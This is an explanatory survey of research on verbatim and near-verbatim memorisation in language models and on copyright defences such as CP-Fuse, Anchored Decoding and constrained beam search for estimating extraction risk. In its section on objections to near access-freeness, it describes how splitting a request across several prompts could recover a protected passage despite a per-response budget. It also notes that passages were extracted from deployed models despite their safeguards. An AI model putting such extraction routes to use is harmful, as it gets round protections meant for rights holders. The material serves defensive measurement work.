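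Zhang and colleagues measured the edit distance between each method's output and the original text, and found that MemFree increased it only marginally, while BloomScrub and R-CAD increased it more. They suggest that a model asked to rewrite a text changes whole sentences, whereas MemFree changes only a few tokens. Rewriting therefore seems to reduce near-verbatim copying in practice, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

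A strict limit also blocks harmless text. One name in NewsQA, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, is longer than 50 characters. With refusals off, the rewriting model can keep such a name, and many of the remaining long quotes contained long names. With refusals on, the system can't give the name in full. A refusal may also reveal that a text is in the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak for other output filters.

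### Near access-freeness

Under US law, copyright infringement requires both access to the protected work and substantial similarity to it. If two poets who have never met write the same poem, neither has copied the other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a mathematical definition on this idea. For each protected work C, it uses a safe model that had no access to C during training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C and every prompt x,

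D(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

Here D measures how far p's output distribution is from the safe model's. There are two main choices:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)), with the sum running over all outputs y

D∞(p ‖ q) = the largest value of log(p(y) / q(y)) over all outputs y

KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the outputs of p, and D∞, the infinite Rényi divergence, is the largest. Vyas and colleagues measure both in bits, but the figures below are in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

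With D∞, the definition directly limits the chance of a copy:

P(copy under p) ≤ e^k × P(copy under the safe model)

A model that never had access to a long passage can produce it only by accident, and the probability of that usually shrinks exponentially with the passage's length. The chance of a copy can therefore be tiny even when k is fairly large. KL divergence gives a similar limit only if the log-ratio stays close to its average. Otherwise, a model could match the safe model most of the time and occasionally reproduce a protected text.

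The definition resembles differential privacy but restricts only what a model outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy it. The definition therefore does not address the Munich court's finding that memorised lyrics in the weights are themselves a copy. It is also not meant to protect privacy, where revealing a few bits of information, such as a medical diagnosis, can be a serious leak however the model words it.

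Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models, q₁ and q₂, is then safe. Their method, CP-Δ, combines them into

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z for D∞

p(y | x) = √(q₁(y | x) × q₂(y | x)) / Z for KL divergence

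where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Each gives the other's memorised text a probability of zero, so the combined model never recites either, and k is only 0.69 nats.

The split works only if all copies of a work are in the same half. If a work appears in up to m documents, the training data may have to be split into m + 1 parts, with a model trained on each. The altered copies that Shilov and colleagues found in web data would make this hard to arrange.

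Computing these formulas over every possible text is infeasible, so Vyas and colleagues applied them one token at a time in their experiment with language models of 125 and 350 million parameters. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the models trained on each half, and for the larger size the average KL divergence was about 0.04 nats per token. The experiment didn't measure copying, and an average over all text is a poor guide to memorised passages, where the two models differ most.

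### CP-Fuse

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that applying CP-Δ token by token leaves long copies, because a very confident model outweighs an uncertain one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model that memorised the passage gives the true one a probability of 0.999 while the other model gives it 0.1. The square roots of the multiplied probabilities are √(0.999 × 0.1) = 0.316 for the true token and √(0.001 × 0.9) = 0.030 for the alternative. The combined model therefore picks the true token 91% of the time, and the formula does not correct for this happening at every step.

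CP-Fuse, their alternative, takes the text so far into account. At each step, it chooses the next-token distribution p* that minimises the larger of these two values, for i = 1 and i = 2:

KL(p* ‖ pᵢ) + log(P(text so far) / Pᵢ(text so far))

P is the probability under the combined model, and Pᵢ is the probability under model i. If the text so far is much more likely under model 1, the second term is larger for model 2, so CP-Fuse shifts the next-token distribution towards model 2. Either the two models then give the continued text the same expected log-probability, or CP-Fuse uses the less dominant model alone. If only one model memorised a passage, the combined model should therefore stop copying it early.

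To test this, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on its own 3,000 examples for 50 passes, until it reproduced them almost perfectly. The table gives results for the first half of each dataset, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. JPlag detects plagiarism in code and gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Method | Code: exact match | Code: JPlag | Abstracts: exact match | Abstracts: BLEU | Stories: exact match | Stories: BLEU |
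|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these examples | 1,470 characters | 1.00 | 1,398 characters | 1.00 | 1,316 characters | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 165 | 0.99 | 111 | 0.23 | 64 | 0.20 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 273 | 1.00 | 342 | 0.58 | 37 | 0.05 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 0.03 | 56 | 0.14 | 28 | 0.02 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 0.01 | 42 | 0.08 | 26 | 0.02 |

The code results show most clearly that a defence can greatly reduce exact copying and still allow near-verbatim copying. MemFree shortened the exact matches by almost 90%, but its worst outputs still scored as near-complete copies on JPlag. CP-Fuse brought both measures close to those of a model that had never trained on the examples.

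CP-Fuse did not make the code less useful. On one set of programming problems, it solved 47%, compared with 42–43% for the undefended models and 32% for MemFree, which sometimes broke a program by changing a variable name. Prompting CP-Fuse with longer openings of memorised stories raised its BLEU score only slightly.

These results depend on splitting the protected works so that none appears in both halves, which the experiment guaranteed. Abad and colleagues leave open what happens when the halves overlap. If both models have memorised a famous poem, neither makes the combined output less likely to reproduce it.

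### TokenSwap

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenSwap, a method also from 2025 that pairs a large model with a small one. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of about a hundred common English words, such as "the", "of" and "because", from the small model and leaves the large model's other probabilities unchanged. Small models usually memorise less, so they are more likely to choose a different word at these points. The large model then continues from text that no longer matches its training data.

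Unlike CP-Fuse, TokenSwap doesn't build on near access-freeness. A small model can also memorise text that is repeated often, and the word list has to be rewritten for each language. The method can't interrupt the copying of text that contains none of the listed words, such as a phone number.

### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding doesn't require a developer to split the training data. It combines an existing "risky" model, which may have memorised protected text, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it looks for the distribution p that is closest to the risky model while staying within a budget kₜ of the safe one:

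minimise KL(p ‖ p_risky) subject to KL(p ‖ p_safe) ≤ kₜ

The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p = (1/Z) × p_safe^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_risky^(1/(1+λ))

If the risky model is already within the budget, λ is 0 and the method uses that model unchanged. If the budget is zero, it uses the safe model alone. For budgets in between, a numerical search finds the λ that uses exactly the full budget.

Suppose again that there are two possible tokens. The risky model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.99, and the safe model gives it 0.05. With a budget of 1 nat, the memorised token's probability falls to about 0.56. With 3 nats, it stays at 0.99, because the two models are only 2.9 nats apart.

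A user sets an average budget of k nats per token, and the method carries over what earlier tokens didn't use:

kₜ = max(0, (t + 1) × k − nats spent so far − prefix debt), counting tokens from t = 0

With k = 1 and no debt, if the first three tokens are easy and use 0.1 nats each, the fourth has a budget of 3.7 nats. Carrying over the unused budget leaves room for an unusual name or fact that only the risky model has learned. He et al. found that a fixed limit per token gave a worse balance between preventing copying and preserving usefulness.

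The prefix debt makes the method stricter when the prompt looks memorised. For each token of the prompt, the program calculates log(p_risky / p_safe), sets negative values to zero, and averages the five largest. A famous opening line produces large values, because the risky model predicts it far better than the safe one. If the debt is 6 nats and k = 1.5, the first four tokens have no budget and come from the safe model. Intervention matters most in these early tokens, because the copied passages in the tests usually began near the start of the output. Removing the debt made the results slightly worse.

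He and colleagues also trained a new safe model, TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, because the two models must normally share a vocabulary and existing safe models had their own. For other pairs, a second version of the method works one byte at a time. (An English token is about four bytes.)

### Six pairs of models

The main tests used extracts from 16 novels under copyright. He and colleagues measured copying in six ways, including the longest shared string and the share of outputs with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.4, and converted each measure m into a normalised copying reduction:

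NCR = (m_risky − m) / (m_risky − m_safe)

An NCR of 0% means as much copying as the risky model alone, and 100% means as little as the safe model. For example, 23.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's outputs reached the ROUGE-L threshold, compared with none of TinyComma's. Anchored Decoding at k = 5 reduced the 23.0% to 4.3%, which gives an NCR of 81% on that measure. The final score is the average over the six measures.

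The table gives each method's best result among settings with an NCR of at least 75%. The first number is the share of correct claims in generated biographies, and the second is a language model's rating of fluency in the novel continuations, from 1 to 5. A dash means that no setting reached 75%.

| Safe and risky model | MemFree | R-CAD | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
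| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 70B | 37% / 3.18 | 37% / 3.38 | 20% / 3.21 | 44% / 3.77 | 53% / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | – | 46% / 3.46 | 23% / 3.75 | 49% / 3.90 | 52% / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 72B | – | – | 18% / 3.26 | 37% / 3.80 | 48% / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | – | – | 25% / 3.95 | 42% / 3.98 | 49% / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 Scout | – | 36% / 3.48 | 27% / 3.97 | 47% / 3.75 | 56% / 4.43 |
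| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | – | 36% / 3.48 | 37% / 4.30 | – | 56% / 4.46 |

Anchored Decoding has the best result in every row, and its scores are close to those of the risky models. Llama 3.1 70B alone had 52% of claims correct and a fluency of 4.04. MemFree reached 75% in only one pair, where it had to block every stored run of three words or tokens, which badly damaged the text.

The comparison disadvantages some methods more than others. The training data of the risky models is secret, so MemFree used a list of passages retrieved for the test prompts instead of a complete filter. CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models, but here one was much weaker. The NCR also does not show how little some models copied without any defence. Only 3.9% of Qwen's outputs and 2.0% of Llama 4 Scout's reached the ROUGE-L threshold. The detailed results for the sixth pair are identical to those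 for the fifth, so the last row of the table is difficult to check.

With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as the large model alone, because the small model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap took 1.3 times as long, and R-CAD took 2.0 times as long. The byte version took 1.5 times as long and needed 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for the large model alone. Most of that delay came from calculating the prefix debt.

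### What a budget rules out

The budget k limits divergence from the safe model but does not directly limit copying. Suppose a memorised passage is 50 tokens long and the safe model gives it a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰, a surprisal of 3 nats per token. A budget of 1 nat per token allows a total divergence of 50 nats over the passage.

The KL limit still allows the model to recite the passage about a third of the time, because a model that does so and otherwise behaves like the safe one has a divergence of roughly 1/3 × 150 = 50 nats. Vyas and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the log-ratio to stay near its average. The worst-case limit is far stricter and caps the probability of reciting the passage at e⁵⁰ × e⁻¹⁵⁰ = e⁻¹⁰⁰. At 3 nats per token, the total budget is 150 nats and neither limit excludes the passage.

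Anchored Decoding is safer than its KL limit suggests because it also restricts each token. If the safe model gives every true token a probability of e⁻³ (about 0.05), a budget of 1 nat per token keeps the probability that the combined model gives each one at or below 0.555. The chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is then at most 0.555⁵⁰, or about one in six trillion. But this bound holds only if the passage comes at the start of the output. After 100 tokens on which the two models agree, the method has 100 nats of unused budget, which is enough to recite the whole passage. Reciting a random seven-digit phone number takes only about 16 nats.

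The measured results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, with outputs of up to 200 tokens, are as follows.

| Setting | Outputs with ROUGE-L of at least 0.4 | Average longest copied run | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.0% | 1.7 words | 9% |
| k = 1 | 0.0% | 1.7 | 43% |
| k = 3 | 0.9% | 2.2 | 53% |
| k = 5 | 4.3% | 3.5 | 53% |
| k = 10 | 9.9% | 5.8 | 54% |
| k = 15 | 20.5% | 9.9 | 54% |
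| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 23.0% | 10.7 | 52% |
| MemFree, 10-grams | 13.7% | 7.6 | 51% |

Real copying was rare at k = 3, although the limits would allow the illustrative passage. One likely reason is that real passages don't use the budget evenly across tokens. An unusual name can need far more than 3 nats, and if the budget is too small at that point, the output departs from the book and seldom returns to it. The prefix debt makes this more likely near the start. When He and colleagues used the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* as a prompt, every tested budget up to k = 10 led to a different continuation, while k = 15 reproduced the same copied text as Llama alone.

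These results come from the tested prompts, however, and do not follow from the guarantee. For this pair, they suggest that k = 3 is a better choice than the k = 5 apparently used in the main comparison, since it leaves about a fifth as many near-verbatim copies and the output is almost as accurate and fluent.

He and colleagues also tested a version that uses D∞, which limits each token's probability to e^kₜ times the safe model's. With a budget of 1 nat, a token that has probability 0.05 under the safe model can reach at most 0.14. This version balanced copying against fluency better, but balanced copying against factual accuracy worse. They prefer KL divergence as the default because courts judge substantial similarity as a whole, and they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for that.

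### Objections to near access-freeness

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits copying in response to a single prompt written independently of the training data, but gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts, or one prompt that draws on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

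A user may be able to get around a per-response budget by splitting a request across several prompts. Suppose the budget is 30 nats under the worst-case version. A single response could contain the 50-token passage with a probability of at most e³⁰ × e⁻¹⁵⁰ = e⁻¹²⁰. But if the user asks for ten tokens at a time and adds each answer to the next prompt, each part uses 30 nats, which is within the budget, so five prompts could recover the whole passage.

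Vyas and colleagues had already discussed a related case, in which the user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would comply too, so the definition permits the copy. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. The argument is weaker when the user supplies only an idea or an opening line and the model produces protected wording from memory.

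A court might not accept closeness to a safe model as a defence. Vyas and colleagues consider their test stronger than the usual test for similarity, but say it is an open question whether courts would accept it. He and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not certify non-infringement, and that it means little unless the safe model is free of protected text. Even openly licensed data can contain famous lines quoted in a blog post.

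The safe model also has to be capable, because a large gap between the two models may mean either that one has memorised a novel or that it knows more. In work by He and colleagues, tight budgets suppressed correct facts about obscure people for longer than facts about famous ones, and a stronger safe model reduced this suppression.

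## Estimating the chance of a near-verbatim copy

Most tests of defences generate one output for each prompt, often by greedy decoding, and compare it with the original. But users usually receive randomly sampled text and can ask again. A defence that changes the model's first choice at a single token may stop the greedy output from matching, even though the model remains almost as likely to copy the passage when its output is sampled randomly. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to calculate that likelihood, first for exact copies and then for all copies within a few edits of the original.

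### The probability of an exact copy

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* how greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked how it ranked each of the next 50. The model ranked the true token first 36 times in a row, then ranked the 37th second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the output diverged from the original. If it had chosen the true token, it would have reproduced the passage, because every later token ranked first. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step gave the model a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

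That chance is the product of the suffix's token probabilities:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | p, s₁ … s₄₉)

Measuring memorisation in this way is called probabilistic extraction. The result depends on the decoding method. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, for example, the probability of the whole suffix is zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40. The tester doesn't have to generate any text, because running the model once over the complete passage gives the probability of each true token in its context. The calculation therefore takes no more compute than a greedy test.

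If P is the chance of a copy in one output, the chance of at least one copy in n outputs is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 16.2% chance of producing the passage, a user has an even chance of seeing it within four attempts and a 95% chance within 17. Repeated attempts matter most for secrets that an attacker can check, such as a credit card number.

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with greedy decoding and would reproduce 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what a casual user would see. The smaller model needed about 17 attempts per email to have an even chance of reproducing as many suffixes as it did with greedy decoding.

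The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo was more likely to reproduce the emails at every number of attempts. The ranking of defences can also depend on the test, as it did when Hakimi and colleagues tested edits to a model's weights.

### Adding up the close copies

To include near-verbatim copies, Cooper and colleagues add up the probabilities of all outputs that are close enough to the original. They call the total the near-verbatim extraction risk:

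Risk(s) = Σ P(v | p), over all outputs v with EditDistance(v, s) ≤ ε

They count edits in tokens and mostly allow up to five (ε = 5) for a 50-token suffix. MemFree can let through a copy with five evenly spaced changes, which is exactly at this limit. With ε = 0, the formula gives the probability of an exact copy.

Their main example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on Llama 1 with 13 billion parameters. The exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, so the model produces it about once in seven attempts. The greedy output has a probability of 0.148 but differs slightly from the original, so an exact-match test of it would record no copying. Another close version has a probability of 0.067, which brings the total for the three versions to 0.358. With further close versions included, the probability of a near-verbatim copy is at least 0.716.

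The hard part is finding all the close versions, because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token suffix, 1.25 trillion ways to replace two, and about 7 × 10²⁸ ways to replace five, not counting insertions and deletions. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense that the model would never produce, but a tester who checked them one by one would still have to score them.

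Random sampling avoids nonsensical results but needs a very large number of outputs. If the risk that an output is a close copy is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the risk is 0.001, it takes about 3,000, and estimating the risk to within roughly 10% takes about 100,000. Doing that for each passage in a test set of 10,000 would take a billion outputs.

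### How constrained beam search works

Cooper and colleagues instead search only among the likeliest outputs. Their version of beam search is "constrained" because it uses the probabilities of the chosen decoding method, here top-k sampling with k = 40. With a beam of 20 candidates, it works as follows:

1. Start with the prompt as the only candidate, with a probability of 1.
2. For each candidate, find the 40 likeliest next tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.
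3. Extend each candidate with each of its 40 tokens, which gives up to 800 longer texts, and multiply each candidate's probability by that of the new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable texts and repeat from step 2.
5. At the last token, keep all 800 texts.
6. Discard those that are more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

A small example shows what the search can miss. Suppose the prompt is "the cat sat", the true suffix is "on the mat", and the limit is one edit. The beam holds two candidates, and the model considers two words at each step. For the first word, it gives "on" a probability of 0.7 and "by" 0.3. After the second word, the three most likely texts are "on the" (0.42), "on a" (0.28) and "by the" (0.27), so the search drops "by the". The table shows the outputs within one edit.

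| Output | Probability | Does the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| on the mat | 0.336 | Yes |
| on a mat | 0.140 | Yes |
| on the rug | 0.084 | Yes |
| by the mat | 0.216 | No |

The search gives a risk of 0.56, while the true figure is 0.776. Its result is always a lower bound, because it adds up the known probabilities of different close copies, and any copy it missed could only increase the total.

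A lower bound of zero would also be correct, so the method is useful only if it finds most of the close copies. Cooper and colleagues explain why it usually does. For a 50-token text to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, and at most nine tokens can be anything other than the model's first choice. Such a text stays near the top of the ranking almost throughout, and the search covers that part of the ranking.

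The search is certain to find any text with a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048. It drops a text only if 20 others are at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than one, which is impossible. All three versions of the *Gatsby* passage are above this level.

The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. For one *Gatsby* passage with a risk of about 0.01, it found 89% of the risk estimated from 10,000 samples. A refined version also drops any candidate that can no longer finish within five edits, which leaves room for others. This usually raises the bound but occasionally lowers it, because the new candidates may push out a close copy without producing one themselves.

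### Results by model and text

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its risk is at least 0.001, or one close copy per thousand outputs. Among Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the search found that 1.42% were extractable exactly and 2.57% near-verbatim. Scoring the true suffixes directly gives 1.61% for exact extraction, so the search missed about one in eight of those passages. It probably missed some near-verbatim copies too.

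The table uses direct scoring for exact copies and the search for near-verbatim ones.

| Model and text | Exact, greedy | Exact, probabilistic | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
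| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |

The greedy exact-match test, which is still the usual one, finds less than a quarter of the extractable passages for OLMo 2 32B and for the largest Llama model. The number of *Gatsby* passages that were extractable only because of near-verbatim copies rose with model size, from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, so an exact measure would have rated them as safe. One of these passages had a total risk of 0.777 when near-verbatim copies were included, because the model almost always wrote a dash with different spacing from the test copy.

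The chance of copying depends as much on the book as on the model. Llama 2 70B could exactly reproduce about 21% of the passages from *The Great Gatsby*, 11% from *Winnie the Pooh* and only 0.3% from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

The share of extraction risk that comes from exact copying varies with the model and the text. For a typical extractable passage from the Enron emails, exact copying made up 5% of the total risk in the smallest Pythia model and 62% in the largest. For *The Great Gatsby*, the exact share was lower in larger Llama models, possibly because they had trained on several editions of the novel. For OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia, the median share was 0.03%. A developer therefore can't estimate the near-verbatim risk by multiplying the exact risk by a standard factor.

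As a check, Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended. Only five passages counted as extractable for any of the three model sizes, and all five contained standard wording from older pages. One described how voters elect a provincial board in the Philippines, in the same words as about 80 other articles.

### When a match shows memorisation

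Predictable text is a bigger problem when the test passages are short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match is evidence of memorisation only if the model is much less likely to produce similar text it has never seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from newer articles, and used greedy decoding.

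With suffixes of ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The newer articles implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent copying could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, which came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. The longer test finds fewer matches, but each is much better evidence of memorisation. Ten tokens is also the length that MemFree blocks, so a fall in ten-token matches would partly reflect the removal of text that the model had not memorised.

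The same comparison can set a threshold for probabilistic extraction. The tester calculates the probability of each of N unseen passages, then gives a suspected copy the value

(1 + number of unseen passages with at least the same probability) / (N + 1)

If four of 5,000 unseen passages are at least as probable as the tested passage, the p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A tester who flags passages with p-values up to 0.1% will wrongly flag about one in a thousand unseen passages. This holds only if the unseen passages resemble the tested ones in source, format and length. A passage that isn't flagged may still be memorised, since another prompt might bring it out.

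To set a threshold for a whole book, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compare it with a later book by the same author. They remove the later book's quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and use the highest probability among the remaining passages as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*.

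Most of this text would in practice never appear in an output. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, someone making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that a realistic number of attempts would produce. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim and 18.7% near-verbatim.

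An output filter only has to deal with memorised text that could realistically appear, while unlearning is also meant to remove memorised text that is very unlikely to appear. This difference could also matter in court. The Munich judgment treated lyrics stored in a model as a copy, but simple prompts were enough to reproduce those lyrics, so it does not settle whether text with a 10⁻²⁰ probability of being generated would also count.

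### Comparing two versions of a model

A more direct way to separate memorisation from prediction is to compare two models, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-Neo and GPT-2. Researchers call a passage counterfactually memorised if the target model reproduces it but a reference model that was not trained on it does not. Training a second large model without each passage would be far too expensive, so *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) used as its reference a version of the same model saved before a late stage of training.

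They tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,000 Python functions from that late stage. Each prompt contained some of the preceding code and the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs. By the 0.75 BLEU rule, the target model produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6% of the functions. The reference model did so for 1.2%, although it had not yet been trained on this data.

Only 0.5% of the functions, or about 25, met the counterfactual definition. Without the reference model, a tester would have counted three times as many. (The two rates differ by only 0.4 points, presumably because the reference model matched a few functions that the target missed.)

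The comparison can understate or overstate memorisation. The reference model may have trained on similar code earlier, which would hide some memorisation. The target model also had more training in programming generally, so it may have produced some functions without having memorised them.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for generated code that does the same thing as the original but is written differently. They had an AI agent run the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compare the results. They counted a function as functionally memorised if at least 80% of the results matched, the BLEU score was below 0.75, and the reference model's version failed the same test. By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter model had memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions, depending on the dataset and programming language. One function it generated was completely restructured,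 with a BLEU score of 0.26, but reproduced values that the original programmer had set for particular cities.

BLEU missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the original, and 67% of the functions with a high BLEU score did not behave like it. A text filter could so block harmless boilerplate and let a company's pricing rules through. Deduplication has a similar weakness. The functionally copied Python functions had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions that the model had not copied.

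### Copied plots and characters

American courts have long recognised that novels can also be copied without much shared wording. In 1930, one court warned that if copyright protected only the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) uses study guides to 118 copyrighted novels to test whether models copy events and characters. The test gives a model the opening of a story based on an event in one of the novels and asks it to write an original story. Other models then check the story against a list of about 20 events from the novel, and a program searches it for the names of the novel's characters, excluding any in the prompt. A story counts as copying if it shares more than five events or more than three characters with the novel. A separate test for literal copying uses passages from 16 novels and counts outputs with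 a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as copies.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B. Fact recall measures how well the model answers questions about the books.

| Version | Literal copying | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

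MemFree nearly eliminated literal copying but had no real effect on the copying of events or characters, as one would expect from a filter that checks only n-grams. The instruction not to copy did little, perhaps because this version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version copied much less of every kind, but it also recalled less about the books. In Mixtral, another model, similar training cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised event copying from 1.3% to 2.0%.

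The event scores are approximate. When Chen and colleagues compared them with human judgements, about a third of the events that the checking model reported were not in the story. Some shared events may also be easy to guess from the opening. The character names are stronger evidence, because the checks on them were more accurate and a model is unlikely to produce the same names by chance.

### Defences tested with the newer measures

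None of the studies cited here evaluated a defence by measuring near-verbatim extraction risk. Tests of MemFree, the goldfish loss and Anchored Decoding scored generated outputs instead. The closest exceptions are Chen and colleagues' test of MemFree on plots and characters, and a small experiment in which Meeus and colleagues tried to suppress memorised functions. The experiment used negative preference optimisation and a related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Every version made the model somewhat less useful. The best compromise came from training the model to prefer a rewritten function that does the same job.

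The missing measurement of near-verbatim risk looks feasible for several defences. A model trained with the goldfish loss generates text like any other model, so constrained beam search could estimate how often it returns to a passage after wrongly guessing a token that was excluded from the loss. MemFree and Anchored Decoding change the probability of each next token, and the search could use the changed probabilities. With a complete MemFree filter, the probability of an exact copy would be zero for any passage in the training data, so the near-verbatim risk would show how well the filter prevents slightly altered copies. BloomScrub is harder to assess because it rewrites finished answers, so a tester would have to sample many answers and count the close copies.

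The calculation also requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models often keep secret, so outsiders can usually study only the outputs. In 2026, studies such as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* recovered long near-verbatim passages of books from deployed models despite their safeguards.
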